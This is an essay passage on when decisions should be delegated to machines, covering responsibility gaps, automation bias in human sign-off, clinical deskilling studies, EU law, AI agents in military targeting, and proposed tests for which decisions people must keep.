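Danaher thinks people should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open. His argument is about *tragic choices*, in which someone has to sacrifice one obligation or value to another. For example, a doctor may have two patients, aged 80 and 50, and the time and equipment to save only one.

Even if she chooses well, she may feel for years that she failed the other patient. Danaher explains this by citing the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire because the obligation a person doesn't meet remains. A man who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and goes to Aruba, may still wish he had seen New York. By contrast, if he believes he got married on a Friday and then learns the date was a Saturday, his old belief disappears.

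People can deny that a choice is tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to somebody else. Passing it on usually moves the burden to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at disturbing material so that other people don't have to. Danaher assumes that a machine would not suffer, so it could make the choice without anyone carrying the burden. But this works only if people do not then look for someone to blame.

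One reply is that somebody still chose to use the machine. Danaher answers with two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field and take the dispute to an arbitrator. They are responsible for going to the arbitrator, which may have been sensible, but not for where the arbitrator draws the line. This is convincing for the farmers, who both agreed to the arrangement and will live with the result, but less so for a hospital, where managers would choose the machine and patients' lives would depend on its decisions.

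Danaher also says that people should delegate tragic choices only to a system they are confident is reliable, but it is unclear what reliability means when there is no right answer. It could mean that the system avoids clearly wrong answers, such as choosing patients by race, but a coin toss might do as well at choosing among the remaining options. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, but thinks that a decision such as how to fund several hospitals involves too many considerations to leave to chance. That is plausible, but the more a machine can improve such a decision by weighing those considerations carefully, the less it looks like a choice with no right answer.

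Companies may also call a decision tragic to avoid blame for it. Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and suggests that insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm. These precautions are sensible, but the doctor's guilt may also do some good by leading her to apologise to the family or ask why the hospital had equipment for only one patient. If nobody felt responsible for the death, someone would have to make sure that people still asked about the equipment.

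### Fifteen people

When a machine makes better decisions than people, reserving those decisions for people does harm. Suppose a machine makes 5 serious errors in 1,000 cases and people make 20. A rule that only people may decide then harms 15 more people in every 1,000. Enoch's doctor wronged fifteen patients in the same way because she wanted to make up her own mind, and a hospital with this rule would require every doctor to do what she did by choice.

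If the machine's mistakes were unrelated to people's, it would spare nearly all of the 20 who would have suffered from human error, but harm about 5 others whom people would have treated correctly. Those 5 could complain that a person would have saved them. Before anyone knows whose case will go wrong, though, all 1,000 are safer with the machine, because each has a 0.5 per cent risk of a serious error, compared with 2 per cent if people decide.

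Let *E* be how bad a serious error is for the person who suffers it, and let *R* be how bad it is for someone to have a machine decide their case at all, even correctly. The human-only rule prevents 1,000*R* of harm and causes an extra 15*E*, so it does less harm overall only if

*R* > 0.015*E*

If a serious error means death, *R* has to be worse than a 1.5 per cent chance of dying, and few patients would accept that risk just to have a human being decide. But many people might gladly accept the extra risk of an unfair parking fine to have a person hear their side. The *R* required also shrinks as the gap narrows. If people made only 6 errors in 1,000, *R* would need to be just a thousandth of *E*.

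Some defenders of dignity will reject this calculation because they think no one should trade respect for safety. Their objection is strong when one person loses respect to make someone else safer. Here, each of the 1,000 people faces both the loss and the gain, so it is harder to see for whose sake anyone would refuse the trade.

The sum also assumes that someone can count the errors. Hospitals can count many of their missed diagnoses, and in Microsoft's simulated cases the gap between machine and physicians was far larger than 15 in 1,000. Purely moral verdicts have no outcome measure, so the committee can't know how many people it wrongs by keeping those decisions for itself, and it shouldn't assume that the number is zero.

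The argument from reasons does not seem strong enough to justify the human-only rule when errors cause deaths. The hospital could hardly tell fifteen families that it accepted the extra deaths because it wanted decision-makers with the right motives. But if the machine and the committee were equally accurate, it would be reasonable to prefer the committee for its motives.

The argument from blame is no stronger. The human-only rule may leave twenty families with someone to blame, while the machine may leave five with nobody. Hardly anyone would choose a greater risk of disaster just to have someone to blame afterwards. To use the machine safely, though, the hospital needs someone whose job is to monitor it, because its 5 errors could become 50 when a different kind of patient starts to arrive.

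Weizenbaum claims that computers are alien to human affairs. If he only means that they will make mistakes, his claim adds nothing, because the 5 errors already include those. If he means that patients will come to think of themselves as objects, that is a further harm, and people should add it to *R* once they have evidence for it.

Susienka's argument is strongest when the people who want a human decision also bear the risk. A patient who prefers a fallible doctor's decision accepts an extra 1.5 per cent risk for herself, and the hospital has good reason to respect that. It has much less reason to impose the same risk on another patient who would prefer the machine. Voters have a similar claim to choose their own government. Children and outvoted minorities also suffer from the voters' mistakes, but they would have even less say if nobody voted.

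The man with chest pain has the strongest claim to decide for himself, because it is his life and he bears most of the risk. If he is competent, the hospital would have to accept his refusal even if a machine could predict with 99.5 per cent accuracy which patients would later be glad that doctors had overruled them. But somebody else has to judge whether he *is* competent, and he gains nothing if the hospital leaves that judgement to whichever adviser is more likely to get it wrong.

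## Does human sign-off keep a decision human?

A hospital that wants a machine's accuracy without giving up human decisions can let the machine make recommendations and have a doctor approve them. But if she approves whatever it recommends, she has delegated the decision to the machine.

### Wrong alarms and missing alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of *commission*, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, in which they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. Some hospitals use colonoscopy software that draws a box round anything in the video of the bowel that looks like a polyp. A doctor makes an error of commission if she cuts out a harmless fold because it had a box round it, and an error of omission if the lack of a box leads her to miss a polyp she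 would normally have noticed.

Sign-off protects poorly against omissions, because the doctor can only refuse decisions she is shown. If the machine sends her only the patients it flags for doubtful competence, she will never see the confused man it wrongly classified as competent.

### An assistant that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied what people do with wrong advice. In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory solved seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

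In the experiment, 121 people were randomly assigned to work alone and 238 to use a page with ChatGPT built in, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some randomly selected problems and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

| Condition | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant set to be right | 71.0% |
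| Assistant set to be wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. Those who had the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who worked alone. Getting more wrong answers from the assistant did not make people significantly less confident.

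Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without the assistant. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. Since people asked for advice on only 53 per cent of these problems, wrong advice seems to have led them to miss a question they would otherwise have answered correctly about a quarter of the times they asked.

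The assistant was wrong about half the time, but people who had it solved about 51 per cent of the problems, slightly more than those who worked alone, so using it wasn't foolish. On these figures, it would have helped as long as it was right more than 36 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But a hospital that relies on sign-off expects the doctor to catch the machine's mistakes, and the people in this study rejected only about one in five of the wrong answers they saw.

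In another experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But they still solved only 45.5 per cent of the problems on which the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had to work without it. People did worse under time pressure. With 30 seconds per problem, those who had received a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one only 6 per cent of the time.

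### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A doctor reviewing a recommendation can also decide that she doesn't know enough to approve or reject it. Quattrociocchi and Capraro had described this ability to withhold judgement as a difference between people and language models. They and a colleague then tested whether people still use it when an AI offers an answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could ask the AI.

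In another experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were at least half sure. Those with AI were right 17 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those without it, yet their average confidence was 74 out of 100, compared with 38. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those without. The results were similar when the advice appeared on screen without anyone requesting it.

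These experiments show that having an answer in front of them makes people much less willing to admit ignorance. This matters for the man with chest pain, because the best verdict may be that nobody can yet tell whether he understands the danger and that someone should talk to him again. The experiments do not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary life, because the researchers picked questions that their model would get wrong. Some stronger models answered many of those questions correctly.

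### Is the pair better than the better partner?

People may accept too much wrong advice and still do better with a machine than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare scores from different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*:

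*g* ≈ (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, so a *g* of −0.23 means the pair scored lower by about a quarter of that spread. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used AI that did not generate text. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI that covers 420 papers.

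| Person with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Better of person alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The second row of the 2026 figures is less reliable than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. For the 2026 review, AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

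In the 2024 review, the effect of pairing people with AI depended on the task and on which of the two was better alone. Pairs did worse than the better partner most clearly when they had to choose between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better than either partner alone when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although there were too few of these results to rule out chance. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (+0.46), but where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

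One team gave people the same kind of AI help with two different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people helped by the AI 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

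A reviewer can make a good machine's results worse. Suppose a machine answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its reviewer rejects about 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones, as people did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. She corrects one of the 5 mistakes but spoils about 7 of the 95 correct answers, leaving 89 right. At those rates, her review would help only if the machine was right less than about 73 per cent of the time. A reviewer who rejected 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 2 per cent of the right ones would raise the score to 96.

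Machine recommendations often come with explanations to help reviewers judge them, but in the 2024 review explanations made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same studies and offers a reason. Explanations were associated with gains when people also found out whether their answers were right, and with losses when they did not. This is only a correlation, but people plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations to believe, and ethics committees seldom get it.

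How people work with the machine may matter more. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when working with AI, even on questions the AI could not solve alone. The comparison is with people working alone, so it doesn't show that the pair did better than the better of the two alone. In a second set of data, the AI only gave one-way advice, which is closer to how sign-off works, and people gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong.

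Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the machine only the parts of a decision that it does better than a person. Almost none of the experiments in their first review had tried this, but in the update, human-machine pairs that divided the work did better than other pairs. For the man with chest pain, the machine could estimate his risk of dying at home, and a doctor could sit with him and judge whether he understood that risk. She would then do part of the work herself instead of approving a finished answer.

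### Does the reviewer keep her skill?

A doctor can catch the machine's mistakes only if she can still do the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four Polish clinics that began using polyp-spotting software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically, depending on the day. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

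They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. If the rate had stayed the same, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of this size would matter, but the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused it. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the team did not report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

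The doctors also seem to have been busier in the later period. The study includes 795 of their examinations from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, counting those with AI, even though it leaves out the first 100 at each clinic after the software arrived. Hurried or tired doctors might miss more adenomas even without losing any skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

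In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

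The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The studies also used different software and counted different growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

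It is not yet clear whether AI erodes doctors' skill. But even a temporary loss would be a problem for sign-off, because a doctor has to check the software while she is using it. Randomised trials suggest that doctors find more adenomas with the software than without it, so patients may be better off overall even if doctors become worse at noticing what it misses.

### What European law requires

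Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

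The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having a clerk sign every refusal. European data protection regulators try to prevent this in their guidelines. They don't count a token gesture as human involvement, and they expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way round the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have had no remedy, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and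 SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

This ruling fits the experiments well because its test is how much the output influences the result rather than who signs. But it leaves unclear how heavily someone must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. Shaw and Nave's participants still followed most of the wrong advice when they had money at stake and had just learned that earlier answers were wrong.

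The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Who takes the blame?

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Worse, he thought, the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and nobody then asks whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight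 works.

Vaccaro and colleagues' results support Green's doubts about what reviewers can do. But people who were better than the AI improved on it, so the results don't show that oversight always fails. Green's demand for evidence still seems right, because a hospital can't tell from a sign-off rule alone whether its doctors are more like the people who judged birds or those who judged hotel reviews.

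In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish wrote about the *moral crumple zone*, named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator, such as a reviewer, may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, and that this protects the system and its makers. This differs from the responsibility gap because the wrong person is blamed, rather than no one.

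Suppose a doctor has to approve 60 of the machine's letters in an hour, and one of them leaves out a patient's fever. The hospital can show that she signed it. Perhaps she should have refused to work like that, but the managers who gave her a minute per letter had much more control over whether anyone would notice the omission.

### A commander and a row of trucks

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that when AI agents interpret intelligence in war, a human may make the final decision to strike and still have very little to base a judgement on. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. These agents use a language model to turn an instruction into a plan, consult sensors and databases, assess the results, and repeat the process until they determine that the task is complete.

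In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent to work out which. The agent searches the available footage, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and names the most likely truck. Older systems could not do this unless somebody had programmed the goal in advance. Davidovic says it is unclear how much progress armies have made with such agents, but she expects them to become common because they are fast and suit the task.

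She thinks four features that make these agents useful also take judgement away from people. An agent has *initiative*, so it decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a human. It *interprets* conflicting reports, such as a drone image showing four vehicles and an intercepted message implying a different number. It breaks the commander's *goal* into smaller goals and may reorder them as the situation changes. It also has a *memory* of earlier events, so it may treat two situations differently when they look the same to the commander.

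Governments and scholars disagree about what kind of human control weapons need. Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, somebody's judgement must be an important part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another. She argues that if an agent chose and interpreted the evidence, the explanation lies mostly in what the agent did.

One objection is that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step. But she replies that if an agent keeps revising its goals, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's may explain what it finally does. Another objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She answers that the agent does too much too quickly for anyone to follow, so another AI system would have to monitor it. People would then be judging whether the monitor worked,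 not whether the target was the right one. She leaves open whether that could be enough.

The most natural objection is that a commander still looks at the evidence and decides whether to strike. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone like the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor makes the final decision to charge an innocent person, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

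Commanders have always relied on human analysts to select evidence for them, and nobody concludes that their decisions were empty. Davidovic could reply that in those cases a human, though not the commander, judged what the evidence meant. That seems right about the analysis, but it is less clear that the commander's own decision must be empty when an agent does the analysis. A commander who can watch the original footage, ask why the agent ruled out the other trucks and wait for an answer may well prevent a strike. Armies want these agents for their speed, though, and a commander who does all this gives up much of that advantage.

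Davidovic concludes that using such agents to interpret intelligence for lethal attacks is unjustifiable under present conditions, but she thinks a ban is unrealistic. Like Green, she fears that insisting on human sign-off distracts from better protections. She recommends more realistic testing, including tests of people and machines working together, and fixed software limits that are not left to a language model to interpret.

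### What the reviewer needs

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that review under pressure can become a rubber stamp. They ask whether the reviewer has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the machine's output. To do so, a doctor in the hospital needs time, independent information, competence and the power to refuse.

The person signing off needs enough time to work out the right answer herself. When Shaw and Nave's participants had only 30 seconds for a short puzzle, they seldom solved it correctly after an AI assistant had given them a wrong answer.

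She also needs information that the machine has not selected. If the machine reads the whole file and gives her a one-page summary, it has already settled whether the remark about the grandchild matters. She could talk to the patient and write down a provisional view before she opens the recommendation, much as some conference reviewers write their own review before an AI comments on it. This takes nearly as long as deciding without the machine, so the hospital might save less money than it hoped.

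To be competent, she must be able to judge such cases without help and know what kinds of mistakes the machine makes. The hospital could have her decide some cases unaided, which would keep her in practice and show whether her skill was slipping.

The person who signs off must be able to refuse in practice as well as formally. If she can agree with one click but must write a page whenever she disagrees, she will probably agree too often. The same is true if her managers question her about every override that goes badly but never about a bad recommendation she approved.

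The hospital can check whether all this works by slipping in a few recommendations it knows are wrong, such as a letter based on another patient's file, and stopping them before they reach the ward. It should count how many she catches and how many sound recommendations she rejects, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every mistake.

Meeting these conditions would make the judgement the doctor's own, but not necessarily better than the machine's. A careful, independent doctor can still overrule a correct recommendation. If the hospital can't afford to meet the conditions, it should admit that the machine is deciding and hold the managers who put the machine in charge responsible for the results, rather than ask a doctor to sign for a judgement she didn't make.

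## How can the line be drawn in a particular case?

A hospital can't have a doctor work through every case independently of the machine, so it has to choose which decisions need a doctor. Researchers have recently proposed several tests for this. Some depend on how well the machine performs and whether people can check its work, and others depend on the kind of decision being made.

### Who judges, and who can check?

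Mühlhoff sorts uses of language models by how much judgement the user hands over and how much "epistemic control" the user keeps, which roughly means knowing what an answer is based on and being able to check it. He published this classification as *From delegation to moral abdication* and summarises it in *New open-access article* (2026).

Suppose two teachers use the same chatbot to mark essays. One grades each essay herself and asks the chatbot to find spelling mistakes she missed. The other pastes in each essay and asks for a grade. He has delegated the whole judgement, and if he hasn't read the essay, he can't tell whether the grade is fair. The two uses look alike on the screen, so Mühlhoff examines the prompts to see who does which part of the work. Mühlhoff's own examples are automated grading and the termination of contracts by public authorities. In both, he argues, the interface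 and the institution's description of the system can hide how much judgement people have delegated.

Mühlhoff thinks people should use language models only as tools, which means they must control the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation risks becoming "moral abdication". A strict reading of this would forbid an expert from letting a model settle thousands of small questions when she could easily check the answers but mostly doesn't. That seems too strict, because she keeps most of the control even though the model does much of the judging.

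*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, rates conversations by how far users hand over decisions that involve their values. A conversation typically reaches the "moderate" level if the user asks what to do at least three times and the AI recommends specific actions instead of helping the user think. The number of requests is a measure of how much someone delegates, but it doesn't show whether they could have checked the answers.

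### A review of urban heat

*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the heat that buildings, traffic and people release in cities. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude for much of the reading. From this, they concluded that researchers should delegate a task only if the AI can do it and they understand the task well enough to judge both the output and how the AI produced it.

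Screening papers met both conditions. Claude read 3,035 titles and abstracts, recommended 513 papers and stated its confidence in each decision. Two researchers independently reviewed the 262 least certain cases. Later the team checked a random sample of 90 papers that Claude had confidently rejected, and none was relevant.

A clean sample doesn't prove that Claude missed nothing. If researchers check *n* rejected papers and find no mistakes, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of mistakes is about

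3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

For 90 papers this is 4 per cent. Claude's first pass was also less reliable than the clean sample suggests, since it had rejected 37 relevant papers that the team had to recover. The screening worked partly because the researchers knew how to look for Claude's mistakes.

The team had more trouble with feedback, as when a hotter city uses more air conditioning and so releases more heat. Claude found many papers that discussed something like this, but the researchers couldn't tell whether its choices were right because they hadn't clearly decided which papers should count. They later decided to count a paper only if it reported the strength of the feedback or gave enough information to calculate it. They could then judge Claude's answers, and 13 papers qualified.

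Requiring people to judge how the AI produced its output is too strict for some tasks. *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Hila, 2026) gives AI proofs checked in Lean as the clearest example of knowledge that people can rely on without understanding it. Nobody can follow all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but mathematicians have good reason to trust it. When people can check only a sample of the output, they have more need to know how the AI works, so that they can work out where to look for mistakes.

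### Handing over what the machine does better

A simpler rule is to delegate the kinds of case that the machine is expected to handle better than the person. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this rule mathematically for machines that act without anyone reviewing their choices. It shows that the most accurate machine is not always the best one to delegate to.

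Suppose a doctor gets 80 of 100 ordinary cases right and 95 of 100 strange ones. System A gets 88 ordinary and 90 strange cases right, and system B gets 94 and 60. System A is better overall, with 178 correct answers to B's 154. But the doctor would keep the strange cases with either system, so she and system A would get 183 right together, while she and system B would get 189. The hospital should therefore choose system B, provided she can tell which cases are strange before she hands over the ordinary ones. Any strange case she mistakes for an ordinary one will go to a system that gets only 60 per cent of strange cases right.

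This rule can conflict with the one Li and colleagues propose. A machine helps most with tasks that people do badly, and people who do a task badly may be unable to judge the result. An outcome measure can remove the conflict, since a doctor who would have missed a rare disease can still find out later that the machine was right.

### What scientists must keep

In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, Engelhardt (2026) considers physics students who can ask an AI agent to program and run a simulation. He argues that delegation is safe exactly when the person who delegates can still validate the output. Physicists rely on standard software without reading its code because millions of users would have noticed a systematic error. A simulation newly written by an agent has only one user, and a wrong result can look as convincing as a right one. The student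 therefore has to test it, for instance by checking that energy is conserved or that smaller time steps don't change the answer. Asking the same model again provides only weak evidence, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

Engelhardt lists five tasks that must remain human. He calls three of them "constitutive of doing science", so better AI would not change them.

| Task | Engelhardt's reason | Constitutive? |
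|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Scientists are responsible for deciding what is worth computing | Yes |
| Choosing the physical model and owning its assumptions | An agent will carry out a wrong model beautifully | Yes |
| Predicting the result first | A person with a prediction has something to test | No |
| Specifying the checks | Leaving this to the system under test is circular | No |
| Taking final responsibility | "The AI said so" is no justification | Yes |

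The argument for having people specify the checks shows only that the checks must be independent of the system. A different program could supply some of them, as Lean does for proofs. The argument for having people choose the physical model rests on a fault in the machine, and a better agent might notice that the model was wrong. People would still have to own the assumptions, which means answering for the decision to rely on them.

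Engelhardt asserts that posing the problem is part of doing science, but gives little argument for it. If a machine chose a question nobody had thought of and the answer led to a cure, Engelhardt could say that no person had done the science, but the patients would still be cured. A more convincing claim, which Braverman makes about mathematics, is that only people can settle what they want to know.

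"The AI said so" is also sometimes a good justification, for the same reason that "the standard software said so" is. But a scientist can't use it to pass on the blame. Engelhardt follows this principle himself. He let AI systems search the literature and draft his paper, but he verified the results and took responsibility for every claim.

### What governments must keep

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions. A decision belongs to this core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences or needs moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Under their proposal, a person must take part in making these decisions, and reviewing the machine's output afterwards isn't enough.

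Their reason is that legitimate authority needs someone who can be punished, removed or overruled, whereas Weizenbaum's was that computers lack wisdom. They also warn that the better a machine gets, the harder it is for officials to question it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

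Engin and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people already decide when they write the rules a machine follows. They reply that no rules written in advance are adequate for these decisions. The second is that another AI could supervise the first, but they answer that this lengthens the chain of supervision without ending it in a person. The third, which they find strongest, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say that it improves the decisions without making anyone responsible for them.

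Their reply about rules works for moral judgement in unforeseen situations, but not for everything else in the core. A fine for parking on a yellow line is coercive, yet its rule is easy to write. For such cases they rely on the claim that authorisation is by its structure a relationship between human beings, which comes close to building the conclusion into the definition.

Engin and colleagues' account of ministers also weakens their argument. Ministers traditionally answer for decisions by officials they have never met, so the accountable person need not be present when a decision is made. Engin and colleagues could reply that a human official was present, but if ministers are accountable because they control their departments, they could also be accountable for the departments' software. Robodebt is a good argument for naming a responsible person in advance. It also supports human review,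 since reviewers might have caught many of the unlawful debts, but that argument depends on accuracy and would be weaker if the machine made fewer errors.

### Ten thousand abstracts

Suppose a medical team wants to find every study of a drug's side effects, and a search returns 10,000 abstracts. Under all these tests, the team can let a machine sort the abstracts, unless Mühlhoff's demand for independent judgement applies to each one. The team can recognise a relevant study and has chosen the question and the checks itself. It can add a missed study later, and nobody's rights depend on a single abstract.

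The team still has to decide how much checking is enough. If the machine rejects 9,000 abstracts and a sample of 90 contains no mistakes, it could still have missed about 370 relevant studies. If the team checked 380 and found no mistakes, that figure would fall to about 90. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on the inductive risk, which is high when a missed study could have reported fatal side effects.

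Engin and colleagues add that a pattern across many decisions can matter even when no single decision does. If every medical team used the same model, they might all overlook the same kind of study. A team that checked only its own sample might never notice, so somebody would have to compare results across teams.

### A new drug

Approving a drug involves several tasks, and the tests give different answers for different tasks. A regulator could let a machine recalculate a trial's statistics or search patients' records for side effects, for much the same reasons as with the abstracts. The decision whether the benefits justify the risks is harder to delegate.

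Suppose that for every 10,000 patients the drug would prevent 30 strokes and cause 5 fatal bleeds. No later event will show how many strokes are as bad as one death. Greenwood and colleagues use a mathematical model that assumes every case has a correct answer, so somebody has to make this comparison before their rule can apply. The regulator could write down a criterion first, as the heat researchers did for feedback. It could then check whether the machine applied the criterion correctly, but that wouldn't show that the criterion was right.

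The Non-Delegable Core gives no clear answer. A regulator can withdraw its approval of a drug, but it can't bring back patients the drug killed, or those who died waiting for a drug it wrongly rejected. If every decision that might lead to a death counts as irreversible, the core includes setting speed limits and repairing roads. If only decisions that nobody can formally reverse count, approving a drug may fall outside it. Engin and colleagues leave such boundaries for later work.

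A standard written for hospitals may be more useful here. In *Accountability for large language models in health care*, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue that a task should be delegated to a system only if three conditions are met. The evidence for the system must be in proportion to the stakes and come from the setting where people will use it. Clinicians must have the time and authority to reject its output. The institution must assign responsibility for foreseeable failures beforehand. Because all three conditions are required, a system's accuracy doesn't excuse weak oversight. A study they cite shows why the setting matters. Language models working alone identified medical conditions with 94.9 per cent accuracy, but members of the public who used them identified the right conditions in fewer than 34.5 per cent of responses.

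A drug regulator could adapt this standard by running a system in the background for several years. The regulator's experts would decide as usual without seeing the system's output, and the regulator would later compare their decisions with it. But nobody would find out what the rejected drugs would have done, so the comparison would be incomplete, as it was for defendants whom judges had jailed.

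### Life support

Suppose a woman has been unconscious for three weeks after her heart stopped. A machine estimates that she has a 2 per cent chance of waking. Her husband says she would want the doctors to stop treatment, and her sister says she would want them to continue.

The doctors may be right to rely on the machine for the estimate if it has predicted such cases better than they have. But the estimate could be wrong if doctors usually withdrew life support from the similar patients in its training records, because nobody knows how many of them would have woken.

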